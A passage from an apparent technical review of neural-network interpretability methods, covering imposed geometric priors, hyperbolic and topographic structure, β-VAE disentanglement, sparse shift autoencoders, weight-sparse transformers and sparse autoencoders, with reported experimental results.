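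Much of the prior's benefit seems to come from helping the model learn place value. OLMo-2's tokenizer turns every number up to 999 into a single token, so a model has to learn that 47 means four tens and seven units. When Hong and colleagues split numbers into separate digits, models without a prior reached 90% accuracy on addition 6.6 times sooner, about as fast as models with the best prior on whole numbers. Adding the prior to the split-digit models helped little.

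Timing also matters, and the best window for the prior ran from 5% to 40% of training. With a prior on numbers in web text, models reached 90% accuracy after 86 million tokens if the prior started at 5% or 10% of training, 112 million if it started at 20%, and 126 million if it started at the first step. The earliest start also harmed prediction of ordinary text about eight times as much. Hong and colleagues suggest that a prior adds little before the model has formed any representation of numbers. Fraser and Wielopolski also delayed their anchor term, but they did so to clear the axis first.

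### Six shapes at once

A useful latent space would need shapes for many concepts, so Hong and colleagues also trained models with six priors at once. The table shows how much the priors raised accuracy, averaged over training, compared with the best model without priors.

| Concept | Target shape | Gain at 53 million parameters (points) | Gain at 1.07 billion parameters (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
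| Numbers | helix | 46.9 | 49.9 |
| Physical dimensions | three-dimensional lattice | 33.9 | 45.0 |
| Cities | sphere | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| Countries | sphere | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| Pairs of positions on two six-step cycles | torus | 22.0 | 17.4 |
| Sums and differences on a small grid | grid | 19.7 | 49.2 |

All six concepts improved in every run at both model sizes, and at 1.07 billion parameters the priors did not worsen prediction of ordinary text on average. In the smaller models, the torus and grid ended training slightly below the best models without priors if the priors were switched off at 40%, but above them if the priors stayed on.

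The results for numbers are the most informative, because the helix doesn't encode which two numbers add up to which sum, whereas the other five targets encode the answers to their tasks. In the task for cities, for example, the model must judge which of two cities is closer to a third, and the cities' positions on a globe are enough to determine that. A gain there shows that the model uses the coordinates it receives, not that a suitable shape helps it learn facts from text.

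Training the priors together also linked concepts to each other. Accuracy on physical dimensions rose 13.5 points more than with the dimensions prior alone, apparently because the dimensions lattice resembles the torus and grid. When Hong and colleagues removed the part of the embedding that carried answers about the torus, accuracy on physical dimensions fell by 44 to 46 points, compared with 1.5 to 5 points in models trained with only the dimensions prior. This test used just two pairs of runs, but it suggests that concepts with similar shapes may share part of the latent space, which would help learning but make it harder to edit one concept without affecting the others.

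### Fine-tuning, multiplication and the 36 domains

The prior can also help a larger model partway through its training. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2-7B, from its checkpoint at 9 billion tokens, on 7,000 two-digit additions. With the prior, the model reached 90% accuracy on new problems about five times sooner and ended at 100%, compared with about 95% without it. With a shuffled helix, the model did not reach 50% within ten passes over the data. At later checkpoints, once the model could already solve more than about 80% of the problems without the prior, adding it made the model worse.

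The helix also interfered with other uses of the same numbers. When Hong and colleagues fine-tuned one model on three operations, the helix raised accuracy on addition and subtraction by 12 to 21 points but lowered it on multiplication by 11 to 12. Multiplication does not fit the circles because it can send two different points to the same place, which no rotation can do. On the circle with period 10, for example, doubling sends both 3 and 8 to 6. They tried other targets for multiplication, including logarithms and prime factors, but none helped on problems in the training format. Applying the helix only to the second number in additions and subtractions avoided most of the harm.

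They fine-tuned OLMo-2-7B on 36 kinds of concept at two checkpoints to test how far the method extends. The targets included circles for cycles, lines for ordered lists, spheres for places and trees for taxonomies. Ten of the 72 combinations showed robust gains. Eight of these were comparison tasks whose targets implied at least 99% of the correct answers. Among targets that did not contain the answers, only the helix for numbers (41.6 points at the earlier checkpoint) and the circle for months (21.6 points at the later one) clearly helped. In many of the other domains, the model without a prior got nearly all or almost none of the answers right, so these results are weak evidence that the shapes are useless there. They do show that the gains for addition are not typical.

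These experiments measure how fast a model learns, not whether people find the resulting space easier to read or whether edits to it are more precise. The closest evidence on steering comes from a test by Hong and colleagues, who kept some three-digit numbers out of every arithmetic problem used in training. When the prior gave one of these numbers the coordinates of another, the model treated it as the other number in 94% to 99% of test problems, in seven of eight runs. The coordinates therefore control the computation, but the researchers set them during training rather than editing them while the model ran.

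### Trees in hyperbolic space

Trees are harder to lay out than circles because they branch. If every category has two subcategories, there are 1,024 categories at the tenth level and about a million at the twentieth. Spacing the categories at each level one unit apart around a circle in a flat plane requires a radius of about 163 for the tenth level and about 167,000 for the twentieth. On smaller circles, categories on different branches have to crowd together.

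Hyperbolic space has more room further out. A circle of radius r in the standard hyperbolic plane has a circumference of 2π sinh r, which grows roughly as eʳ, while a flat circle's circumference is only 2πr. The same two levels then need radii of 5.8 and 12.7, and each further level adds about 0.7. *Modeling Multi-Dimensional Cognitive States in Large Language Models under Cognitive Crowding* (2026) states more generally that a tree fits into hyperbolic space with limited distortion, within a radius that grows only in proportion to the tree's depth. The survey *Hyperbolic Large Language Models* (2025) adds that such embeddings preserve both the fine divisions near the leaves and the broad ones near the root.

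Nickel and Kiela brought this idea to machine learning in 2017 with Poincaré embeddings, which represent hyperbolic space as the inside of a ball. General categories tend to lie near the centre and specific ones near the edge. The same Euclidean distance corresponds to a larger hyperbolic distance closer to the edge.

Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026), in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, apply hyperbolic space to the named concepts of a bottleneck. They start from a model that other researchers had trained to place images and text in one hyperbolic space. In that model, each concept has a cone that opens away from the centre, and more specific concepts and matching images should fall inside it. The half-width of the cone is

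ω = arcsin(2K/(√c ‖c̃‖))

where ‖c̃‖ grows with the concept's distance from the centre, c = 0.1 sets the curvature and K = 0.04 sets the overall width. A general concept such as "animal", with ‖c̃‖ = 0.27, would have a cone of 70 degrees. A more specific one such as "dog", with ‖c̃‖ = 0.5, would have a cone of 30 degrees.

A concept's activation measures how far inside its cone the image lies:

activation = max(0, η − φ/ω)

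Here φ is the angle between the image and the axis of the cone, and η sets how strict the test is. If η = 1 and an image lies 15 degrees from both axes, "animal" has an activation of 0.78 and "dog" 0.51.

The cones also change what an edit does. In an ordinary bottleneck, a user can switch off "animal" and leave "dog" on. In Uyterlinde and colleagues' method, switching off "animal" also switches off every concept whose embedding falls within its cone, so one correction removes a whole branch of related concepts. The method adjusts the width of the cone according to the parent's distance from the centre, using a rule fitted to 10,000 pairs from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The correlation behind this rule is 0.73, so distance explains only about half of the variation in the width needed, and some edits will miss a subcategory or switch off an unrelated concept.

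On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object, the hyperbolic bottleneck classified 72.2% of images correctly. A flat bottleneck built on the same underlying model scored 69.5%, and one built on a flat model trained on the same images scored 67.9%. Matching the shape to the concepts improved accuracy here, as well as the behaviour of edits.

### Units on a sheet

Topographic networks arrange a layer's units (the individual coordinates of its embeddings) in a shape, instead of the values of one concept. The designer assigns each unit a position on a two-dimensional sheet and trains the network to make neighbouring units respond to similar inputs, as neighbouring cells do in much of the brain's cortex. On the resulting map, a person might see, for example, a patch of units that respond to verbs.

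Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, trained a small language model with 784 units per layer on a 28 × 28 grid. For each pair of nearby units, they computed the correlation r between the units' activations and the inverse d of their distance on the grid. The spatial loss for a layer is

spatial loss = ½(1 − corr(r, d))

The loss is 0 if correlation follows closeness perfectly, 0.5 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they are exactly opposed. Unlike CKA, it depends on the individual coordinates, because rotating the latent space would change the correlations between units. It does not determine where each concept goes.

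Verbs and nouns formed separate clusters on TopoLM's map. Moran's I, a clustering measure that is near 0 for a random layout and 1 for perfect clustering, was 0.48, compared with 0.11 in a model without the spatial loss. The spatial loss made the model moderately worse at predicting text and at grammar. Its prediction loss on ordinary text rose from 2.966 to 3.075, so it gave the correct tokens about 10% less probability on a geometric average. Its score on BLiMP, a test of grammar, fell from 0.76 to 0.71, but its score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, rose from 0.65 to 0.68.

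Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, smooth the weights instead of the activations. They lay out each unit's incoming weights on the sheet, blur the sheet, and reward a high cosine similarity between the original C and the blurred copy C′:

total loss = task loss − τ × average cosine similarity of C and C′

The performance loss depends largely on the strength τ. Language models scored close to their ordinary versions on BLiMP. An image classifier lost 3% in a comparison where an earlier topographic method lost 6%, but the classifier lost 25% at the strongest setting.

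*Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2025) restricts the connections inside attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different words, so that each unit interacts mainly with its neighbours on the sheet. It uses no extra loss. The model averaged 75.3 on GLUE, compared with 76.9 for a control that also had one attention head and 78.1 for an ordinary model with several heads.

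The Topoformer's maps showed smooth patterns for distinctions such as animate and inanimate, but locating a distinction on a map does not necessarily make clear what any unit represents. Binhuraib and colleagues write that the main dimensions of organisation "were not easily interpreted". Activations for different categories also overlapped heavily, as they do in ordinary models.

Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, tested this directly in small image classifiers, using a simpler penalty on differences between neighbouring units' weights. Individual units became no more selective for particular classes (0.234 without the penalty and 0.236 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1), and accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.6%. But the 16 units that responded most to a class gained influence over that class's score.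 Copying their activations from one image to another changed the score 2.79 times as much as copying those of 16 random units, up from 1.68 times without the penalty. Ranka and colleagues call these sets of units clusters, although they chose them by activation, not position. The units were only 6% closer together on the sheet than in the ordinary network, so their extra influence may have little to do with their arrangement.

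Fine-tuning can add topography to a pretrained model. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model so that its units for images, sound and language shared one sheet. They report that the model remained competitive with non-topographic versions, and that activating or suppressing a cluster biased or impaired the matching kind of perception. Researchers can therefore edit the model by targeting a cluster. They can also edit units scattered across a layer, so the sheet may mainly make the right units easier to find.

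### Imposing the wrong shape

A network can learn a shape that does not suit its concept. CKA reached at least 0.91 in all 216 runs that used the intended targets in Hong and colleagues' screen, even though most of those targets brought no clear benefit. Networks also fitted shuffled versions of the torus and grid almost perfectly. A circle in a plot of the latent space would therefore show that the structure term worked, but not that the concept is circular or that the model uses the circle.

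Examining a trained model does not always show which shape is right. Hong and colleagues used simple linear readouts to try to recover the target coordinates from eight trained language models. This worked in all eight models for 27 of 34 domains, but the readouts often recovered coordinates for the wrong shape almost as well. The right shape can also depend on the task. Weekdays form a circle for the question "What is three days after Friday?" but a line for "Which came earlier this week?" Numbers likewise need different arrangements for addition and multiplication.

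Copying the geometry of a stronger model avoids the need to choose a shape by hand. In small models trained from scratch on two-digit additions, copying the finished OLMo-2-7B's arrangement of numbers gave 75% to 85% of the helix's benefit. It was less useful for fine-tuning OLMo-2-7B itself. At the 42-billion-token checkpoint, accuracy was 17.6% with the copied arrangement, 18.0% with no prior, and 28.3% with the helix. Copying also requires a stronger model that has already been trained without the imposed shape.

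## General constraints that name no concept

Some methods impose a general property on the whole network, such as independent latent dimensions or few connections between units, and people work out afterwards what the resulting parts mean. These methods need no labels, unlike anchors and concept bottlenecks. The designer also doesn't have to choose a concept and know its shape, as they would to lay it out on a circle or a helix.

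### The case for doing without labels

Labels limit a model to concepts that someone thought of in advance. In *β-VAE*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) compared a method that uses no labels with DC-IGN, a network that receives labels for some factors. On pictures of chairs, both methods gave the viewing angle its own part of the latent space. Only the method without labels also found two unlabelled factors, the chair's width and leg style.

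Independence between latent dimensions is a plausible requirement when separate factors produce the data. For example, if an apple's size gives no information about its colour, an encoder that has to describe apples with independent numbers might settle on size and colour. Researchers call a latent space disentangled if each dimension varies with only one such factor.

The case for few connections concerns the computation. If a unit reads from only three others, a person can check all three.

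### One latent dimension in a β-VAE

The encoder of a variational autoencoder outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each latent dimension, and the decoder receives a random draw from that distribution. Higgins and colleagues train the network to maximise

E[log p(x|z)] − β × KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is the log-probability that the decoder gives to the original input, averaged over the random draws. It is high when reconstruction is good. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution for this input, q(z|x), lies from a fixed prior, p(z). In the prior, every dimension is an independent bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary variational autoencoder. For one dimension, the divergence is

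KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

This penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ² = 1, which means the dimension holds only noise. A dimension with μ = 1.5 and σ² = 0.1 has a penalty of 1.83. The loss therefore penalizes every dimension that carries information, and β scales the penalty.

A small linear example shows the effect of raising β. Suppose two factors vary across the training data, with variances 1 and 0.3, and each has its own latent dimension. If the decoder is linear and assumes output noise of variance 0.1, the best σ² for a factor of variance λ is 0.1β/λ, up to a maximum of 1.

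| β | Large factor: σ² | Large factor: squared error | Small factor: σ² | Small factor: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |

Raising β makes both dimensions noisier. The small factor's dimension becomes pure noise at β = 3, and the large factor's at β = 10. Higgins and colleagues saw the same pattern in images, where a high β blurred the reconstructions and dropped factors that changed only a few pixels.

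The KL term also encourages the embedding's dimensions to be independent. Averaged over the data, it equals the information the embedding carries about the input plus the divergence between the overall distribution of embeddings and the prior. *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (2018) points out that the dependence among the dimensions cannot exceed this divergence, because the prior's dimensions are independent.

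Independence alone would still allow rotation, but the encoder adds separate noise to each dimension. At β = 1, the two factors in the example need noise of 0.10 and 0.33. After a 45-degree rotation, each dimension would mix both factors, and the factors would get equal noise whatever the noise level in each dimension. The objective therefore favours one factor per dimension, unless two factors need equal noise, when the rotated version is just as good.

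### Results on simple shapes

Higgins and colleagues tested the method on 737,280 images of hearts, ovals and squares that differed in position, size and rotation. To measure disentanglement, they generated pairs of images that shared the value of one factor and recorded how much each latent dimension differed within the pairs. They then trained a linear classifier to identify the shared factor from these differences. The classifier was right 99.2% of the time for a β-VAE with β = 4, 61.6% for an ordinary variational autoencoder and 84.9% for the principal components of the pixels.

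Rotation took up two dimensions, which behaved like a cosine and a sine. The network had formed a circle without a target shape.

The right β depends on the data and the network. Higgins and colleagues used 4 for the shapes and 250 for photographs of faces, and values that were too low or too high gave entangled dimensions. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) describes a variant that gradually raises the permitted KL divergence, so that the network can add factors while keeping earlier ones separate. A designer must still choose the settings, by using some labels or by varying each dimension and looking at the images.

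### The impossibility theorem

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no method can disentangle arbitrary data from the inputs alone. The theorem assumes at least two independent, continuous factors whose values are not available to the learner. It does not restrict how the factors produce the inputs.

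The proof extends the rotation argument to factors with any distribution. Rotation preserves a round, bell-shaped cloud of points, but it pushes the corners of an evenly filled square outside the square. Locatello and colleagues therefore stretch each factor so that its distribution becomes a bell curve, rotate the result so that every new coordinate mixes all the old ones, and then undo the stretching. The table applies this method to brightness and size, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a 45-degree rotation.

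| Brightness and size | Stretched | Rotated | Stretching undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.50) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| (0.50, 0.84) | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0.24, 0.76) |
| (0.84, 0.50) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.76, 0.76) |

Over all images, the pairs in the last column are also independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. But increasing only the size, from the first row to the second, changes both new numbers.

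A second process could draw the new numbers at random, convert them back to brightness and size, and produce every image exactly as often as the first process does. A method given only the images cannot determine which process made them, so its embedding must be entangled with respect to at least one of the two sets of factors.

The theorem does not rule out success on particular data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that some models may naturally converge on the true factors, because real data have structure that a model's inductive biases can match. The separate noise in a β-VAE creates one such bias. The images alone are not enough to confirm that the model found the right factors.

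### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues tested how well such preferences work in practice by training six methods, including the β-VAE, on seven sets of synthetic or simple images. They used six regularisation strengths, each with 50 random seeds, for each combination of method and image set, training 12,600 models in total.

The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, and method and strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed, so a poor setting with a lucky seed often scored higher than a good setting with an unlucky one.

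This matters more because researchers could not reliably identify the lucky runs from any score that works without labels, such as reconstruction error. Locatello and colleagues also chose settings on one data set and reused them on another. With the same measure of disentanglement, the chosen setting matched or beat a random one in 59.3% of trials, compared with 80.7% when the data set also stayed the same.

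Stronger regularisation generally made the dimensions of the encoder's random draws less correlated, as intended. However, researchers usually use the encoder's means as the embedding, and the dimensions of those means became more correlated under every method except one that penalises their correlation directly.

Locatello and colleagues found no reliable sign that models with higher disentanglement scores needed fewer examples to learn a downstream task. They caution that few of their models were well disentangled, so the test provides little evidence about well-disentangled embeddings.

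Architecture can supply a stronger preference than these regularisers. In *Structure by Architecture*, Leeb, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2023) built a decoder that receives each latent variable at a different layer, and trained it on reconstruction alone. Early variables pass through more layers, so they tend to encode complex factors such as an object's shape. On 3D-Shapes, a set of rendered scenes, the network scored 0.974 on a disentanglement measure from 0 to 1, against 0.235 for a β-VAE. A control that passed all the variables to every layer scored 0.299, so the ordering seems to matter. However, the factors in 3D-Shapes are independent by design, and Leeb and colleagues warn that the method is not guaranteed to recover the true factors.

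### Extra information that rules out the alternatives

A method is identifiable if, given enough data, it recovers the true factors except for their order and scale. The theorem shows that disentanglement is not identifiable from inputs alone, but fairly weak extra information can make it identifiable.

One constraint comes from paired examples, where the learner knows that the two images in each pair differ in few factors, but not which ones. The first two rows of the table above could be such a pair. Between them, one number changes if the images are described by brightness and size, while two change in the alternative description. A method that looks for the description with the fewest changes can therefore reject the alternative.

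An auxiliary label, such as a photograph's location, can help even if it doesn't name a factor. Suppose two independent factors both have variance 1 at one location, but variances 1 and 4 at another. A 45-degree rotation leaves the coordinates uncorrelated at the first location but gives them a covariance of −1.5 at the second. Requiring independence at both locations rules out the rotation. Locatello and colleagues recommend studying related sources of information, including grouped examples and the order of events.

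### Sparse shift autoencoders

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of paired examples to language models. One pair is "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". Each text involves five concepts, but only three change.

If a language model stores concepts linearly, its embedding is z = Ac, where c lists the concept values and the columns of A are the concept directions. Subtracting one embedding from the other cancels everything that the two texts share:

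z̃ − z = A(c̃ − c)

A sparse shift autoencoder compresses and rebuilds these differences. It minimises the reconstruction error while a constraint limits the average number of latent dimensions active for each pair. In practice, Joshi and colleagues instead limit the sum of the latent dimensions' absolute values, which is easier to optimise.

The proof first shows that perfect reconstruction determines the concept changes up to an invertible matrix, which could still mix them. It then uses the sparsity limit to rule out mixing. For example, if half the pairs change only concept A and half change only concept B, the correct solution uses one dimension per pair, while a 45-degree mixture uses two. Reordering or rescaling the dimensions keeps the count at one, so their order and scale remain undetermined.

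The guarantee requires varied pairs. For every concept, the pairs that keep it fixed must together change all the other concepts. Two concepts that always change together would be inseparable. The concepts that vary within pairs must also have linearly independent directions, so there can be no more of them than embedding dimensions. That is realistic for pairs that differ in a limited set of ways. Joshi and colleagues suggest that users could also pair texts at random, but random pairs might vary far more concepts than Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 embedding dimensions allow.

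They tested the method on that model's final layer. The table gives the correlation between the learned dimensions and the true concepts, where 1 is perfect. They compared the method both with Gemma Scope, a published sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary embeddings, and with a linear probe that had access to the labels.

| Test | Sparse shift autoencoder | Gemma Scope | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
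| Language of single words | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthful answers | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Flattering answers | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusals | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The method had its clearest advantage with correlated concepts, which an autoencoder given only single embeddings can easily merge. In the last four tests, which used existing text collections, it led Gemma Scope by 0.01 to 0.08, and the labelled probe did better than both in all four.

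Joshi and colleagues report that higher correlations generally went with more accurate steering vectors. But when they gave the autoencoder more latent dimensions than there were varying concepts, steering became more accurate even though the correlation fell substantially. Good steering may therefore not require recovering the true concepts. The method leaves the language model unchanged, so it imposes structure on a second latent space fitted to the model's embeddings.

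### Weight-sparse transformers

Sparsity in a network's weights also restricts rotation. Suppose two neurons each read a different concept, stored on its own coordinate of the embedding. This takes two nonzero weights in total. If the embedding were rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron would have to read both coordinates, which takes four. A tight limit on nonzero weights therefore favours putting each concept on a single coordinate, even though nobody names the concepts.

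Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code under such a limit. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually tightened the limit until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Zeroed weights still received updates, so a weight could become nonzero again if its update was large enough. They also limited activations, allowing about one in four to be nonzero.

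To test whether the models had become easier to understand, they wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, a set of units and the connections between them, that could do the task alone. They used a learned mask to delete units, fixing each deleted unit at its average activation.

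At equal task loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code about equally well. Deleting only a circuit's units severely impaired performance.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines which mark the model writes.

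Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than the size of the circuit, because the explanation predicted behaviour that the researchers had not used to find it.

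### What sparse weights cost

When Gao and colleagues made the weights sparser without changing the number of units, circuits shrank but the model predicted code less well. When they added units but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, circuits shrank and predictions improved, since each unit had fewer connections and more arrangements were possible during training.

Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Better software could reduce this, but they expect sparse models never to be as efficient as dense ones. They suggest studying small sparse models for patterns that larger dense models may share. In early tests, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their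 embeddings. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark.

### Circuits that misdescribe the model

A small circuit that does a task may still work differently from the model it came from. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Drori trained sparse models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that their circuits were smaller. The same search found a circuit for the nonsense task of continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 units were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she".

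In a harder pronoun task, Drori searched for circuits using only sentences that named one man and one woman. The full model was also right on 81% of sentences with two people of the same gender, but many of the circuits failed on almost all of these because they used a shortcut that the model did not rely on.

Drori attributes the problem to the search for circuits, not to sparse training. Deleting units can change what the remaining ones do, and the search keeps whichever combination gives the right answers. Drori also set deleted units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues had fixed them at their averages. Setting them to zero gave smaller circuits but may have made those circuits less faithful.

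### Explaining single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study single weights without choosing a task or extracting a circuit. They set one weight to zero in the complete model, record where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write short rules for when the weight matters. One weight in Gao and colleagues' model mattered at the words "import" and "from". Restoring it only at those words undid all the damage from removing it, and restoring it everywhere else undid none.

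A rule passes if restoring the weight where the rule applies recovers at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring it elsewhere recovers at most 25%. It must also apply to no more than half of the text, which excludes rules that are nearly always true. The strictest test required a weight's average score to pass reliably over ten fresh samples of text.

| Model | Weights set to zero | Nonzero weights explained, one fresh sample | Nonzero weights explained, ten fresh samples |
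|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | about 99% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | about 98% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | none | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | none | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Out of 1,000 weights, the sparse model has about 20 that are nonzero, and the rules explain two of them, leaving about 18 unexplained. In the dense model, all 1,000 are nonzero, and the rules explain 15, leaving 985. So most of the gain in readability comes from having fewer weights to explain.

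The rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. Most check only the current word or its neighbours, so a weight that depends on a sentence's meaning would count as unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore regard their figures as a lower bound.

### Readable dimensions and readable connections

With a β-VAE, people can change a few numbers one at a time and watch how the image changes. The encoder that computes those numbers is still an ordinary dense network, so a person may know that a dimension represents size without knowing how the encoder computes it.

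In a weight-sparse model, a person can follow the computation from one unit to the next, but what each unit represents may be less clear. Only some units in the quotation-mark circuit had the same meaning throughout the training data. In harder tasks, Gao and colleagues found concepts spread over several units that also had other functions. A person can still use the connections to see what an edit might disturb. The quotation-mark circuit uses only nine of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network, so changing those components could affect other behaviour through the remaining 32.

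Neither kind of constraint lets a designer reserve a place for a particular concept. A β-VAE may drop a factor that matters to its users because that factor changes few pixels, and a sparse transformer may split a concept across several units. Someone must also examine the trained network to learn what its parts mean, as with an unconstrained network.

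## Finding structure after training instead

If researchers still have to examine a network after training it under a general constraint, they might do better to train it as usual and improve the tools for examining it. Most interpretability research takes this approach.

### The case for leaving training alone

A network predicts better when it reflects the structure of its data, so ordinary training already arranges many concepts sensibly. Prieto and colleagues' word autoencoders arranged the months in a circle without being explicitly trained to. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found similar shapes in Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's open language models. They wrote template sentences that varied only one thing, such as a temperature or a day of the week, and plotted the layer 19 embeddings along the main directions in which they differed.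 The days formed a cycle. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as a second dimension. Moving an embedding from the average position for one value towards the average for another changed the model's answers smoothly, which suggests that the model uses these shapes.

A designer could easily have chosen a worse structure. Someone who thought of colour as a ring of hues, for example, would have left out lightness. Steerling-8B's library has very few concepts for alignment, and Hong and colleagues' helix harmed performance on multiplication. Correcting such a choice requires retraining the model, whereas a researcher who dislikes one interpretation of a trained model can fit another to the same weights.

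The most capable models also come from ordinary training. Steerling-8B performs worse than several ordinarily trained models, even ones of its own size. Anyone who wants to understand the strongest systems in use has to look for structure in them after training.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

The main reading tool is the sparse autoencoder. If x is an embedding from the trained model, the autoencoder computes feature activations z and a rebuilt embedding x̂:

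z = max(0, xW)

x̂ = zD

Training chooses the matrices W and D to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λR(z)

Each row of D is the direction of one feature and has length 1. R(z) penalises activity, for example by adding up the activations, though some versions instead keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. Most versions also add learned offsets. There are usually far more features than dimensions.

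Suppose three features share a plane: "polite" at (1, 0), "letter" at (0, 1) and "polite letter" at (0.6, 0.8). The embedding (1.2, 1.6) can then be read exactly as either 1.2 × "polite" + 1.6 × "letter" or 2 × "polite letter".

| Reading | Rebuilt embedding | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × "polite" + 1.6 × "letter" | (1.2, 1.6) | 2.8 |
| 2 × "polite letter" | (1.2, 1.6) | 2.0 |

The penalty favours a "polite letter" feature, but the model may store politeness and letters separately and never use the combination. The description would then contain a unit that the model lacks. The "polite" feature also stays inactive on polite letters, so anyone using it to find polite text would miss them. Researchers call this absorption, and Barez and colleagues list it among the known failures of sparse autoencoders, along with duplicate features and features that never activate.

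A sparse autoencoder also imposes structure, but it imposes it on the description of the model and leaves the model's weights and outputs unchanged. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* that tools assuming a fixed geometry find features that "mirror the imposed prior". Miller and colleagues' orthogonality penalty added another such assumption.

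The description is also incomplete. When the rebuilt embeddings replace the originals at one layer of a language model, the model predicts text less well. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that with the best autoencoders of the time, it usually did only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Explaining a whole computation would require replacements at many layers, and their errors could add up.

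### Circles in pieces

Bhalla and colleagues asked how a sparse autoencoder represents a concept that lies on a curve. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, three features 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every day, because any point is a positive mixture of at most two of them. The autoencoder could also use seven features, one for each day.

| Day | Activations of three shared features | Activations of seven day features |
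|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0, 0) | "Monday" 1, others 0 |
| Tuesday | (1.07, 0.90, 0) | "Tuesday" 1, others 0 |
| Thursday | (0, 1.15, 0.65) | "Thursday" 1, others 0 |

Bhalla and colleagues call the compact solution "capture" and the other "tiling". Capture preserves the circle, but its features make little sense individually. For example, the second shared feature is active from Tuesday to Friday, and someone who saw only those days would struggle to name it. Tiling gives each feature an obvious name, but the names don't show that the days form a circle.

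They proved that capture is possible when the concept lies in a k-dimensional subspace that some k features span, reconstruction is good, and the cosine between any two feature directions is below 1/(2k − 1). That limit is 1/3 for a plane and 1/7 for four dimensions. The proof assumes an ideal method of choosing features, so a trained encoder may do worse.

To see what trained autoencoders do, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial 128-dimensional embeddings by adding points from a few known shapes. They fitted autoencoders with 512 features and varied how many could be active at once. For each shape, they measured how much of its variation a group of features could reproduce, using about as many features as the shape has dimensions. This score peaked at around four active features. Unrelated shapes shared features when fewer could be active, and when many more could be, redundant features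 responded to overlapping stretches of the same curve, some short and some long, which they call dilution.

They report that autoencoders fitted to real language models mostly end up in this diluted state, with some values of a concept split too finely and others covered several times. This may explain why two autoencoders fitted to the same model often disagree, since a circle can be cut into pieces in many equally good ways. It may also explain why editing one feature is unreliable, since the edit can push an embedding off the curve. So when an autoencoder splits a concept into fragments, that is not evidence that the model stores it in fragments.

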